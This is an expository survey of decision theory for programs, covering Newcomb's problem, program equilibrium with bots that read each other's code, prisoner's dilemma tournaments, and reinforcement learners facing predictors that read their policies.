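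To do this, the agent needs a diagram of what depends on its output. Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2015 that it was not yet clear how to draw logical dependence in such a diagram, or how to trace a change through it. Their shorter paper *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* treats diagrams and proof search as two approaches to the same problem. A counterpossible is a statement about what would follow from something logically impossible, such as a fixed program returning an output it does not return.

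### Choosing the program from outside

In June 2026 the AI researcher Beren Millidge proposed a definition of functional decision theory that needs neither diagrams nor proofs. The environment is a program, Env, that takes a policy as its input and returns a payoff. The best policy is the one that maximizes this payoff:

Policy* = argmax Env(Policy).

For Newcomb's problem, Env looks almost the same as the earlier world program:

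```
def env(policy):
    forecast = policy()
    big_box = 1000000 if forecast == "one box" else 0
    choice = policy()
    return big_box if choice == "one box" else big_box + 1000
```

The agent is now an argument to the program. If you pass in an agent that returns "one box", you get $1,000,000, and if you pass in one that returns "two boxes", you get $1,000. To model an imperfect predictor, you can add one line that sometimes reverses the forecast. If it does so 1% of the time, one-boxing averages $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000.

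McAllister's 2011 account of Dai's theory already scored whole policies. Millidge's version makes it easy to see that the forecast and the choice agree because the code calls the same policy twice. An exact twin of the agent would also appear in the code as another call to `policy()`.

The $5 and $10 problem disappears. Env hands over whichever bill the policy returns, so the program that returns 5 earns $5 and the program that returns 10 earns $10. Each run is an ordinary calculation with a different program, so nobody has to suppose that a program returns something it doesn't. Likewise, in the example with PA, passing in a program that always returns 1 earns $10.

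Benson-Tilsen had already noted that his agent would evaluate its options correctly if it reasoned about a range of policies instead of its own output. He chose not to design it that way because he wanted to understand agents that can recognize copies of themselves by logical deduction.

An outside search can miss such copies. Suppose Env calls `policy()` for the choice but uses Nesov's `agent2()` for the forecast. Passing in a new policy then changes the choice but not `agent2()`. If `agent2()` returns "one box", the search finds $1,001,000 for two-boxing and $1,000,000 for one-boxing, so it recommends two-boxing. The search gets the right answer only if whoever writes Env already knows that the predictor's answer depends on the policy and writes the forecast that way. An agent that searches for proofs could discover that `agent2()` returns the same answer it does.

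Demski and Garrabrant think this is most of the difficulty. To try out different agents in a problem, you have to divide the world into an agent and everything else, with a hole where the agent goes. An agent inside the world doesn't find it divided this way. The agent is one fixed program, and asking what would happen if it acted differently is still asking about something impossible.

### An override at run time

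Millidge also uses his version to explain where causal decision theory differs. That theory judges an action as if something outside the situation had set it by hand. In a program, this means overwriting a value while the program is running:

```
def causal_env(policy, override):
    forecast = policy()
    big_box = 1000000 if forecast == "one box" else 0
    choice = policy()
    choice = override
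    return big_box if choice == "one box" else big_box + 1000
```

The predictor sees the policy but not the override. Setting the override to "two boxes" always earns $1,000 more than setting it to "one box", so two-boxing is right in this environment.

Millidge illustrates the override with a cosmic ray. An agent is programmed to take one box, and the predictor reads the program and puts the million in the opaque box. At the moment of choice, an unpredictable cosmic ray flips a bit in the agent's hardware, and the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. He argues that causal decision theory assumes every choice can work like this. The agent should take both boxes if it can override its program without the predictor knowing, but only one box if it can change its behavior only by changing the policy that the predictor reads.

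Real cosmic rays would give a programmer no reason to write a two-boxing program. Suppose a ray reverses the choice with probability e after the predictor has filled the boxes. A one-boxing program then earns 1,000,000 + 1,000e dollars on average, and a two-boxing program earns 1,000(1 − e), so the one-boxing program's lead grows with e. An override favors two-boxing only if the agent can decide when to use it.

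On this view, the two sides disagree about the environment, not about how to choose within it. A causal decision theorist can reject this while agreeing that nothing will interrupt the program and that the predictor has foreseen her choice. She sets the action by hand to work out what it brings about, without expecting anything to escape the predictor. Timeless decision theory also overwrites a value, the output of the decision formula, without claiming that the formula will malfunction. Millidge's code shows clearly what each theory holds fixed, but it doesn't settle which of these the agent should hold fixed, or whether an agent should do what you, from outside, would program it to do.

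### Writing the program and searching it

Both approaches start from a correct world program, and the choice of program can settle the answer in advance. Suppose a lesion causes cancer and also makes people more likely to smoke, although smoking itself is harmless. The question is whether someone who enjoys smoking should avoid it because it would be a sign of the lesion. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010) argues that if the lesion affects the choice, it must have determined part of the agent's code. Under Dai's theory, the agent chooses its whole code afresh, so the theory ignores the lesion's supposed influence and recommends smoking.

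One commenter liked the explanation but thought that reframing the problem this way "seems like cheating". The original story included the correlation, and the world program leaves it out. You could put it back by having the lesion determine which program the agent runs, but then you could no longer choose the agent's program. Newcomb's problem doesn't have this difficulty because the predictor reads the code without changing it.

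The agent must also be able to complete the search. Slepnev called his own proof search completely impractical. Searching through policies is easy when there are only two, but the number of policies grows very quickly with the length of the input. A ten-bit input has 1,024 possible values, so with two actions there are 2¹⁰²⁴ policies, a number with 309 digits.

Millidge does not say how an agent should model its environment or search so many policies, and he regards these as practical problems for every decision theory. He also notes that the environment program might never finish, for example if two agents each try to simulate the other. Randomized policies can sometimes prevent this. For a single agent in Newcomb's problem, the search takes two runs of a five-line program.

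## 2010 to 2026: comparing programs by their results

Ranking programs is harder when the payoff also depends on a second program that can read the first one's code. Researchers have studied this case mainly through the prisoner's dilemma, and programmers have competed in tournaments based on it. A program's ranking depends on the opponents and problems it faces, so people disagree about which comparisons are fair.

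### The prisoner's dilemma with readable code

In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, a podcast interview from February 2026, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld describes a simple prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players can either take $1 or give the other player $3. Giving counts as cooperating and taking counts as defecting. Your own payoffs are:

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
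|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $3 | $0 |
| You defect | $4 | $1 |

Defecting earns you a dollar more whatever the other player does, but if both of you defect, you each get $1 instead of $3.

In the program game, each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's code. Suppose your opponent's program can predict what yours will do and cooperates exactly when yours does. You then get $3 if your program cooperates and $1 if it defects. You could get $4 or $0 only if your opponent's program predicted wrongly. This is Newcomb's problem with smaller prizes. The $3 you receive when your opponent cooperates corresponds to the million in the opaque box, and the $1 you gain by defecting corresponds to the visible $1,000.

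LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, also call the two problems analogous. The main difference is that Newcomb's predictor wants nothing for itself, while your opponent in the program game would like to get your $3 and give nothing back. The two programs also have to predict each other at the same time.

### Programs that cooperate with exact copies

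McAfee in 1984, Howard in 1988 and Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004 all arrived at the same solution, which LaVictoire and colleagues call CliqueBot:

```
def clique_bot(other):
    return "cooperate" if other == my_own_code else "defect"
```

If your opponent submits CliqueBot, you get $3 by submitting it too. CliqueBot defects against anything else, so any other program earns you at most $1. Neither player can gain by changing only their own program, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Tennenholtz called this kind of equilibrium a program equilibrium.

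The same method can enforce lopsided deals. In Oesterheld's example, one player cooperates 60% of the time and the other always cooperates, and each program defects if the other player submits anything but the agreed code. With the payoffs above, the first player averages $3.40 and the second $1.80. The second player would get only $1 by breaking the deal, so she would accept it as long as the first player cooperated more than a third of the time.

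CliqueBot's weakness is that it compares text. If your opponent adds a space, or rewrites the rule as "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise, cooperate", the two programs defect against each other. Players therefore have to agree on the exact code in advance.

Another approach is to run the opponent's program and copy what it does, but if both programs do this, each runs the other, which runs the first again, and neither finishes.

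### Cooperating when there is a proof

LaVictoire and colleagues replace running the opponent with proving something about it. Their FairBot searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that the opponent will cooperate:

```
def fair_bot(other):
    if PA_proves("other(fair_bot) == 'cooperate'"):
        return "cooperate"
    return "defect"
```

As long as PA proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. It is less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent with the code. Vladimir Slepnev proved in 2012 that they cooperate, using Löb's theorem, the result that can also lead a badly designed agent to take $5 instead of $10:

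1. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".
2. If P is provable, FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, so P is true.
3. Step 2 follows directly from FairBot's code, so PA can prove it.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves P as well.
5. So a proof of P exists. Both FairBots find it, and both cooperate.

The two programs do not have to be identical. Let A be the statement that the first program cooperates and B the statement that the second one does. A proof of A makes the second program cooperate, and a proof of B makes the first one cooperate. A proof of "A and B" would make both statements true, so Löb's theorem applies to the combined statement. Two FairBots written in different programming languages will therefore cooperate.

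The proof does not depend on cooperation being the better outcome. Oesterheld points out that "cooperate" and "defect" are only labels here. A program that defects if it can prove that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates, will defect against itself by the same argument. The programmer therefore has to choose whether the program looks for a proof of cooperation or a proof of defection.

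No real program can search through all possible proofs. According to Oesterheld, Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that the result still holds when each program searches only for proofs up to a fixed length, if the limits are high enough. The limits can differ between the two programs.

### Taking advantage of unconditional cooperators

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, and so earns $3 when it could have earned $4. LaVictoire and colleagues see this as a fault. They compare CooperateBot to a cold virus that "chooses" not to mutate into something worse, since nobody thinks they should repay the virus by infecting their friends.

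Their PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent will cooperate with PrudentBot and that the opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it.

The second proof needs one more axiom, that PA is consistent. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot will cooperate. To prove that FairBot defects, PrudentBot has to rule out a proof in PA of the false statement that DefectBot will cooperate. PA alone cannot rule this out because it cannot prove its own consistency. With the extra axiom, PrudentBot can prove that FairBot would defect against DefectBot, and PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate with each other.

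The table gives what each program in the left-hand column earns against each opponent, using Oesterheld's payoffs:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | $3 | $0 | $0 | $3 | $0 | $6 |
| DefectBot | $4 | $1 | $1 | $1 | $1 | $8 |
| CliqueBot | $4 | $1 | $3 | $1 | $1 | $10 |
| FairBot | $3 | $1 | $1 | $3 | $3 | $11 |
| PrudentBot | $4 | $1 | $1 | $3 | $3 | $12 |

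PrudentBot comes first, but a small change to the list of opponents can put another program ahead. With three CliqueBots instead of one, CliqueBot earns $16 and PrudentBot $14. FairBot leads if the original list instead gains a program, described by Oesterheld, that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot. FairBot earns $3 from this program and PrudentBot $1, which brings their totals to $14 and $13.

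Oesterheld takes such a program seriously because a player might choose at random from a list that starts with CooperateBot, where each later program checks how you treat the one before it. If your program meets CooperateBot, it may be inside a test that a program further down the list is running, and defecting could lower your payoff. He also thinks PrudentBot checks the wrong thing. It looks at how the opponent treats DefectBot, which is a different program from yours. Ideally, your program would find out whether this opponent would still cooperate if your program defected.

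In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), a longer version of the same work, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues looked for a sense in which one program of this kind could be the best. They found obstacles to several natural definitions of "best", and noted that Anderlini and Canning had already proved similar impossibility results for programs that read each other's code.

### The 2013 tournament

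In 2013 Alex Mennen ran a prisoner's dilemma tournament for programs on the forum LessWrong, with a prize of half a bitcoin. Each entry was a function written in Scheme that received its opponent's code and had ten seconds to answer. Every entry played one round against each of the others. A program that failed to answer got the payoff for cooperating, while its opponent got the payoff for facing a defector, so nobody could gain by crashing.

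*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* reports that the top three of the 21 entries all ignored their opponents' code and acted at random. Margaret Sy's program, which defected about 80% of the time, won with 39 points.

Luck played a large part. Three of the entries were functionally identical CooperateBots, yet they scored 24, 26 and 28. One commenter ran the tournament another 100 times and averaged the scores:

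| Entry | What it did | Original score | Average of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret Sy | Acted at random, mostly defecting | 39 | 34.95 |
| rpglover64 | Acted at random, half and half | 38 | 32.03 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Acted at random, half and half | 36 | 32.48 |
| selbram | Defected against everyone in the original run | 34 | 36.15 |
| Quinn | Cooperated with the CooperateBots, otherwise waited nine seconds and defected | 33 | 37.08 |

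Quinn's program, which came first in the reruns, made use of the time limit. Many entries ran their opponent's code to see what it would do. Any program that ran Quinn's twice would exceed ten seconds and score nothing for that round.

Another commenter thought that the entrants with the most elaborate programs had prepared for opponents like themselves and neglected the simple ones. He expected that in a second tournament, programs that recognized random players and defected against them would easily beat the original winners. So even the averaged ranking applies only to these 21 entries. Oesterheld guesses that about 30% of the programs in such a tournament do nothing useful, which is a good reason to exploit CooperateBots there, but not when your opponent is an expert.

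A much larger experiment had a similar result, although its programs could not read each other's code. In the 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod held two tournaments in which programs played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. The winner was Tit for Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* restored the surviving entries and ran them against a modern library of more than 250 strategies. According to *A new preprint* (2025), the blog post announcing the study, the best of the original entries came 16th.

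### Simulations that finish

Programs that run each other need some way to stop. Oesterheld's solution, from his paper *Robust program equilibrium*, is to cooperate without looking at the opponent a small fraction of the time:

```
def grounded_bot(other):
    if random() < 0.01:
        return "cooperate"
    return other(grounded_bot)
```

When two of these programs meet, each call has a 1% chance of stopping the chain, so the chain is certain to end eventually, after an average of 99 simulations. The last program cooperates, and each of the others copies that answer. Daniel Filan, who conducted the interview, found so many simulations wasteful, and Oesterheld agreed that a clever compiler could skip most of them.

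Suppose the program cooperates blindly with probability ε, and your program cooperates with it with probability c. It will then cooperate with probability ε + (1 − ε)c, so you can expect to earn

3[ε + (1 − ε)c] + (1 − c)

dollars. This increases with c whenever ε is below 2/3, so your best response is to cooperate every time. If ε is 0.01, always cooperating earns you $3 and always defecting earns you $1.03.

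The program also cooperates with some proof-based programs, such as one that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will cooperate". Oesterheld's program either cooperates blindly or copies its opponent, so the statement is easy to prove.

Games with three players are harder because each program must simulate both of the others. With only a 1% chance of stopping at each simulation, the simulations multiply faster than they end. Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer solved this by having all the simulations share one list of random numbers. Each level of simulation removes the first number and passes on the rest. A program stops when the first number on its list is below ε, so all the branches stop at the same depth.

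These programs respond to what an opponent does, not to how its author wrote the code. Oesterheld calls them more robust for this reason, but says nobody has turned this intuition into a formal definition.

### Yudkowsky's condition for a fair problem

When told that one-boxers end up richer, causal decision theorists usually reply that the predictor rewards irrational people, and that anyone could just as easily invent a predictor that rewards two-boxers. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2010) tries to separate the two cases by calling a problem "decision-determined" if the rules for calculating the payoff refer to nothing about the agent except what it chooses in the decisions it faces. The rules may not mention the agent's code, name, genes or reasons for choosing.

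Newcomb's problem qualifies because the agent's choice determines both whether the box is filled and what the agent takes. A version whose predictor is right 90% of the time also qualifies, if that accuracy is the same however the agent reaches its decision. Nozick's original version does not qualify, because his predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who decides by tossing a coin. Nor does a version whose predictor leaves the box empty for followers of one particular theory, whatever they would choose.

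Causal decision theory does best in a narrower class of problems, where the payoff depends only on actions the agent has already taken. For the wider class, Yudkowsky describes an agent called Gloria, who works out the payoff each choice gives to anyone who makes it and picks the choice with the highest payoff. If she knows the rules, no other agent can systematically do better on these problems. Yudkowsky claims that a causal agent who expected to face such problems, and who cared only about the results, would want to become like Gloria, but he doesn't claim to have shown that she is rational.

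By this standard, the program game is unfair against CliqueBot, because CliqueBot reacts to the text of a program. The game is closer to fair against FairBot, which reacts to what a program can be proved to do.

### Why results alone are not enough

*A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (Altair, 2013) compares evidential decision theory, causal decision theory and Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT) as algorithms. Each receives a diagram of what depends on what and calculates the expected utility of every action. They differ in how they change the diagram before calculating.

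One of Altair's problems supposes that a parasite makes people both ill and fond of cats. Liking cats is harmless and adds a small amount of utility s, while the illness costs a large amount B. Evidential decision theory recommends liking cats only if

s/B > P(ill | likes cats) − P(ill | doesn't like cats).

If the illness is 100 times as bad as liking cats is good, the theory recommends avoiding cats whenever cat lovers' risk of illness is more than one percentage point higher than other people's. Altair counts this as a mistake, because liking cats doesn't give anyone the parasite. Altair thinks causal decision theory gets this problem right but fails in the prisoner's dilemma, because it defects against a player who reasons the same way.

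TDT adds a point to the diagram for the result of its own calculation and connects that point to every place where the same calculation occurs. Altair illustrates this with two ancient calculating machines, one Mayan and one Chinese, that multiply the same two numbers. Neither machine affects the other, but anyone who learns one answer knows the other. Likewise, a TDT agent expects a player who runs the same calculation to make the same choice, so it cooperates.

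Comparing only how people fare would not produce Altair's verdicts. People who avoid cats are healthier on average, so a contest scored by health would favor evidential decision theory. Yudkowsky's answer to a similar case about chewing gum is that a gene partly determines the outcome, so people who abstain do better because of their genes, not their choice. Altair defines the correct answer as the one that maximizes expected utility, but admits in a footnote that our intuitions partly determine what counts as maximizing it. The comparison therefore shows which algorithm agrees with those intuitions in the chosen examples.

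### Problems that name a theory

A 2012 post on LessWrong, *Problematic Problems for TDT*, tested Yudkowsky's condition. In its first problem, Omega announces that it has already simulated a TDT agent facing this same problem. It put the million in the opaque box if the simulated agent took one box. As a world program, this is:

```
def world():
    forecast = tdt()
    big_box = 1000000 if forecast == "one box" else 0
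    choice = agent()
    return big_box if choice == "one box" else big_box + 1000
```

A TDT agent knows that its choice matches the simulated agent's, so it takes one box and gets $1,000,000. Any other agent can work out that the simulated agent takes one box, so it can take both boxes and get $1,001,000.

In the second problem there are ten boxes, and each participant may take only one. Omega puts a million dollars in the box that a TDT agent is least likely to take, choosing the lowest-numbered box if there is a tie. The best a TDT agent can do is pick at random, which gives it a 10% chance of getting the money. Everyone else can work out that the money is in box 1.

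The post argues that these problems are as fair as Newcomb's, because the reward depends only on which boxes the agent takes. One commenter objected that everyone except the TDT agent knows they are not in the simulation. The TDT agent lacks this information because of what program it is, not because of what it chooses. Another participant agreed that this was unfair, but said Yudkowsky's definition fails to exclude it.

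The definition gives two answers for the first problem. The rules mention only the agent's choice, so they satisfy the condition as Yudkowsky states it. But they violate his further assumption that each choice pays the same to every agent who makes it. A causal agent who takes both boxes gets $1,001,000, while a TDT agent who took both would get $1,000, because the simulated agent would also have taken both.

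A very small difference between programs can change which choice is best. Commenters imagined two TDT programs, Alice and Bob, that are identical except for a comment containing the program's name. If Omega simulated Alice and reveals her code, Alice has to take one box. Bob sees that the code isn't his, so he can safely take both. The post's author worried that programs this sensitive to their differences would behave like CliqueBots in a prisoner's dilemma. Another commenter answered that the prisoner's dilemma is symmetrical. Alice and Bob each see a program that differs from their own only in its name, so they can still expect to make the same choice.

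A follow-up problem removes the advantage of knowing that you are not the simulated agent. Omega tosses a fair coin to decide whether to simulate a causal agent or a TDT agent, and doesn't reveal the result. If the causal agent takes both boxes and the TDT agent takes one, the causal agent averages $501,000 and the TDT agent $500,000. One commenter denied that this was a victory for causal decision theory, because both agents would get $1,000,000 if the causal agent also took one box. The causal agent's mistake costs it $499,000 and the TDT agent $500,000.

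For any program, you can write a problem like the one with ten boxes by putting the money in the box that the program is least likely to take. The program will win at most 10% of the time, while another program that always takes that box will always win. If such problems count as fair, no program can earn the most in every fair problem. A programmer can ask only that a program do as well as it can in each one, even if a different program would have earned more.

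### Newcomb's Revenge

Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* describes Newcomb's Revenge, a problem that rewards two-boxers without mentioning any decision theory. You again face a transparent box with $1,000 and an opaque box. A demon has tried to find out what you would do in the original Newcomb's problem. It has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if you would take both boxes there, and nothing if you would take only one.

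Everyone should take both boxes in the Revenge, since that choice doesn't affect the contents. Those who would two-box in the original problem get $1,001,000, and those who would one-box get $1,000. Schwarz sees no reason to call this less fair than the original, where the demon gives $1,000,000 to people disposed to one-box.

Yudkowsky's condition does exclude the Revenge, because it lets the payoff depend only on decisions that the agent definitely faces within the problem. This matches a real difference between the two problems, since an agent can get the million in the original problem by choosing well there, but no choice it makes in the Revenge will help. Taken literally, however, the condition also excludes counterfactual mugging, where Omega pays on heads according to what the agent would have done on tails. Anyone who accepts counterfactual mugging as a fair test needs another reason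 to reject the Revenge.

You can also satisfy the condition by combining both problems into a larger one. Suppose a program will face each of them once, with perfect prediction. A program that one-boxes in the original gets $1,000,000 there and $1,000 in the Revenge, or $1,001,000 in total. A program that always two-boxes gets $1,000 and then $1,001,000, or $1,002,000 in total. Gloria would therefore take both boxes in the original problem.

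If the program will face only one of the two, let p be the probability that it is the original. One-boxing there is the better policy when

1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p) > 1,000p + 1,001,000(1 − p),

that is, when p exceeds about 0.50025. The programmer has to decide which problem is more likely, and the definition of fairness doesn't help with that.

### Who should choose the problems?

Schwarz concludes that without more information about the world, we can't say whether it is better to be a one-boxer or a two-boxer. One reader replied that we do have such information. People often decide whether to trust someone by judging their character, which resembles Newcomb's problem, while demons that punish trustworthy people are rare. Another commenter answered that real people value integrity, their reputation and other people's welfare as well as money, so everyday cases of trust may not have the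 payoffs that the comparison with Newcomb's problem requires.

Yudkowsky had made a similar appeal to everyday life, using a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds you stranded in the desert and will rescue you only if he expects you to pay him once you are home. In Yudkowsky's version, the rescue costs the driver $20 and you would pay him $100. The driver cares only whether you will pay, not how you reason, and he leaves behind people who would not pay. But Yudkowsky admits that even this case doesn't fully meet his condition, because some people may blush more easily than others, or wrongly believe that they will pay.

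Of these writers, Yudkowsky comes closest to specifying an unbiased set of problems. The 2012 post invited proposals for amending Yudkowsky's definition to exclude problems that name a theory. In the 2026 interview, Filan told Oesterheld that there still seemed to be no accepted notion of a fair problem. Oesterheld thought most people agree that the payoff should depend on the agent's behavior and not on which theory it follows, but said this "still isn't enough".

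## 2015 to 2026: learning programs in environments that can read them

Comparing programs in advance requires knowing the predictor's rule, but a program that learns by reinforcement does not need to know it. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and comes to favor those that have brought high rewards. The standard theory of such learning assumes that the reward depends only on the situation and the action. A predictor that reads the program breaks this assumption, and common learning methods can then settle on two-boxing even though one-boxing would bring a higher reward.

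### Rewards that depend on the policy

Reinforcement learning is usually modelled as a Markov decision process, in which the current state s and the learner's action a determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, add the learner's policy π, which gives the probability of each action in each state. The reward becomes R(s, a, s′, π), where s′ is the next state, and the probabilities of the next state can also depend on π. This resembles Millidge's Env(Policy), except that the policy now changes as the program learns. Two learners can take the same action in the same state and receive different rewards because one was more likely to take it.

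Bell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers can't tell which it has chosen, so they treat the car the same way every day, and careful driving will probably look well worth the extra travel time. But once drivers know that cars of this type are always careful, they cut in front of them. The random trial doesn't measure this effect of a careful policy, because the car is careful only on some days.

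An environment can also run the agent to find out what it would do. In an example from *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021), after each action the environment reruns the agent on the same history with all past rewards set to zero. The agent gets a reward of 1 if it would have taken the same action and -1 if not, so it is rewarded for ignoring rewards. This is hard to learn because an agent that discovers the pattern from its rewards and acts on it is no longer ignoring them.

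### Planning several steps ahead

In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015), Everitt, Leike and Hutter had already asked what the two classical theories recommend to an agent that makes several decisions in a row. Their agent plans but doesn't learn. It starts with an accurate model of its environment, including a hidden state that may be correlated with its actions. In Newcomb's problem, the hidden state is whether the opaque box is full.

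An evidential agent with more actions to come can update its beliefs about the hidden state on its next action alone, or on its whole policy, including what it would do in situations that may never arise. Causal decision theory extends to sequences of actions in only one way. It treats each action as an intervention, which provides no evidence about the hidden state, so intervening on the actions one at a time or all together makes no difference.

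In one example, the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. The predictor errs 1% of the time, and the box is equally likely to be full or empty before the agent takes its own actions into account. Four of the policies have these values in dollars:

| Policy | Evidential, next action | Evidential, whole policy | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't look, take one box | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
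| Don't look, take both | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| Look, then take one box | 500,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Look, then take both | 501,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |

In the third row, looking is not evidence about the contents, so an agent that updates only on its next action expects to find the box full half the time. But an agent that updates on its whole policy already counts its later one-boxing as evidence that the box is full.

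But the second agent wouldn't keep to that policy. As in the transparent version, it would take both boxes after seeing the million. Everitt and colleagues accept only policies that the agent would still follow at every later step, so both evidential agents refuse to look and take one box. An updateless agent could look and still take one box.

Before the predictor makes its forecast, the causal agent will pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 for two-boxing. The fine leads it to take one box, and it ends up with $700,000, compared with the $501,000 it expects without the contract. The evidential agents expect $990,000 without the contract, so they don't sign.

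The two evidential agents choose differently in a variant of Altair's parasite problem, in which infected people are more likely to pet kittens. The illness lowers utility by 10, and having a doctor remove the parasite lowers it by 4. An agent that updates on its whole policy knows it wouldn't pet a kitten if it met one, which it takes as evidence that it's healthy, so it skips the doctor. The other agent doesn't have this evidence yet, so it sees the doctor. Everitt and colleagues calculate that skipping the doctor is worth about −3.5 to the first agent and −4.3 to the second.

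These numbers depend on an odd detail of the model, which gives infected agents who meet no kitten a second choice that has no consequences, with a probability of one half for each option. Without this dummy choice, the first figure becomes −5.1 and both agents pay the doctor.

### A run of repeated Newcomb

Bell and colleagues study value-based learners, which keep an estimate of the reward for each action and mostly take the action with the highest estimate. Their predictor follows the same rule as Aaronson's, filling the opaque box with the probability p that the learner takes one box, but the prizes are smaller: $10 in the opaque box and $5 in the other. The policy therefore earns

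p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

dollars a round on average. Always taking one box earns $10 and always taking both earns $5, yet for any fixed p, two-boxing pays $5 more than one-boxing.

Consider a learner that plays in blocks of 100 rounds. It gives a 90% chance to whichever action paid more per round in the previous block, and a 10% chance to the other. It starts out favoring one box. With average luck, the results are:

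| Block | Chance of one-boxing | Average for one box | Average for both boxes | Total for the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | $9 | $14 | $950 |
| 2 | 10% | $1 | $6 | $550 |
| 3 | 10% | $1 | $6 | $550 |

After the first block, two-boxing looks $5 better, so the learner switches to it permanently. It has fallen into the same trap as the one-boxer that experimented with taking both boxes.

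The learner mistakenly treated $14 as the reward for taking both boxes. It could expect that much only while it usually took one box, because $9 of the $14 came from the predictor's response to its policy. A learner that kept a score for each policy would compare $950 with $550 and return to one-boxing. Bell and colleagues mention recent methods that estimate the value of whole policies, but they don't know how practical these would be.

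The result also depends on the length of the learner's memory. Suppose that after the first block it averages over its entire history and reconsiders every round. After about 21 rounds of favoring two-boxing, its average for two-boxing has fallen from $14 to just under $8.80, slightly below its average for one-boxing, so it switches back. It keeps switching, and in the long run it takes one box about 76% of the time and earns about $8.82 a round.

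Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner's policy settles, it settles on a ratifiable policy, meaning one the learner has no reason to deviate from. The proof assumes that the learner's estimates become accurate and that it increasingly takes the action with the highest estimate. In their Newcomb problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes every time. The result doesn't apply to the learner with the long memory, because its policy never settles. A learner can also settle on one-boxing if it stops experimenting before it finds out that two-boxing pays more, and it then earns twice as much as a learner that found out.

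A designer can use results like these to work out which learning rules lead to which payoffs, but not which choice is rational in a single round. In a repeated game, if today's choice affects what the learner does tomorrow, it also affects tomorrow's forecast, so a causal decision theorist may have a reason to take one box today that is missing from the original problem.

### Predicting the act instead of the odds

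The learner's trouble comes from a predictor that knows how likely the learner is to take each action but not which one it will take in a particular round. Bell and colleagues note that in most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts the act itself with fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomize in a way the predictor fails to foresee. The reward then depends only on the act, and the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process. With perfect forecasts, one-boxing pays $10 every time and two-boxing pays $5, so even a simple learner ends up taking one box.

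This fits two earlier findings. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen, 2016) reports that unmodified learning algorithms run on Newcomb's problem reached the solution with the highest expected utility. *Doing what has worked well in the past* (Oesterheld, 2018) shows that an agent that chooses whatever has worked best in the past follows evidential decision theory.

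Bell and colleagues consider their version more realistic for AI systems. Such a system can act pseudo-randomly, while someone who knows its source code can still work out the odds of each action.

### Learners that never settle

In some problems, a given learner can't settle on any policy. In Death in Damascus, you choose between staying in Damascus and fleeing to Aleppo, and Death goes to the city where he expects you to be. In Bell and colleagues' version, Death chooses with the same odds as you, and you earn 10 if you avoid him and nothing if you don't. The best policy is to choose each city with probability one half, and no other policy is ratifiable. A learner that always has a favorite city, and tries the other less and less often, can't settle on equal odds.

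A softmax learner can mix more evenly. It chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is its estimate of that action's reward and β is a "temperature" that falls over time. At high temperatures all actions are about equally likely, and at low temperatures the learner nearly always takes the action with the highest Q.

Bell and colleagues tested softmax learners on a variant of Death in Damascus in which meeting Death in Aleppo gives a reward of 5. If a learner goes to Aleppo with probability q, its average reward is 10 − 5q for going there and 10q for going to Damascus. These are equal when q is 2/3, which is also the best policy, with an average reward of about 6.67. The temperature after n rounds was n^(−α), so a larger α meant faster cooling. They ran at least 20,000 trials of 5,000 rounds for each α they tested, and 510,000 for each one between 0.5 and 0.55.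 The learners reliably reached the best policy if the temperature fell slowly enough.

They had less success with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. The opponent chooses each move with the same probability as the learner does. A learner that always played rock would always draw, and no policy does better. But when the learner tries paper against an opponent that nearly always plays rock, it wins, so it switches to paper. The opponent then switches too, which makes scissors look better.

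In five runs, the learners experimented 1% of the time and kept moving between the three actions in longer and longer cycles. Bell and colleagues suspect that such learners never settle in this game, but they haven't proved it. They did prove that softmax learners can't settle in another three-action problem, which they built so that learning pushes the policy away from the only ratifiable one.

### Planning for the worst case

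In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that compares whole policies using infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alex Appel. Unlike an ordinary Bayesian agent, which assigns a probability to every possibility it considers, an infra-Bayesian agent can leave some possibilities without probabilities and judge each policy by its worst expected result across those possibilities.

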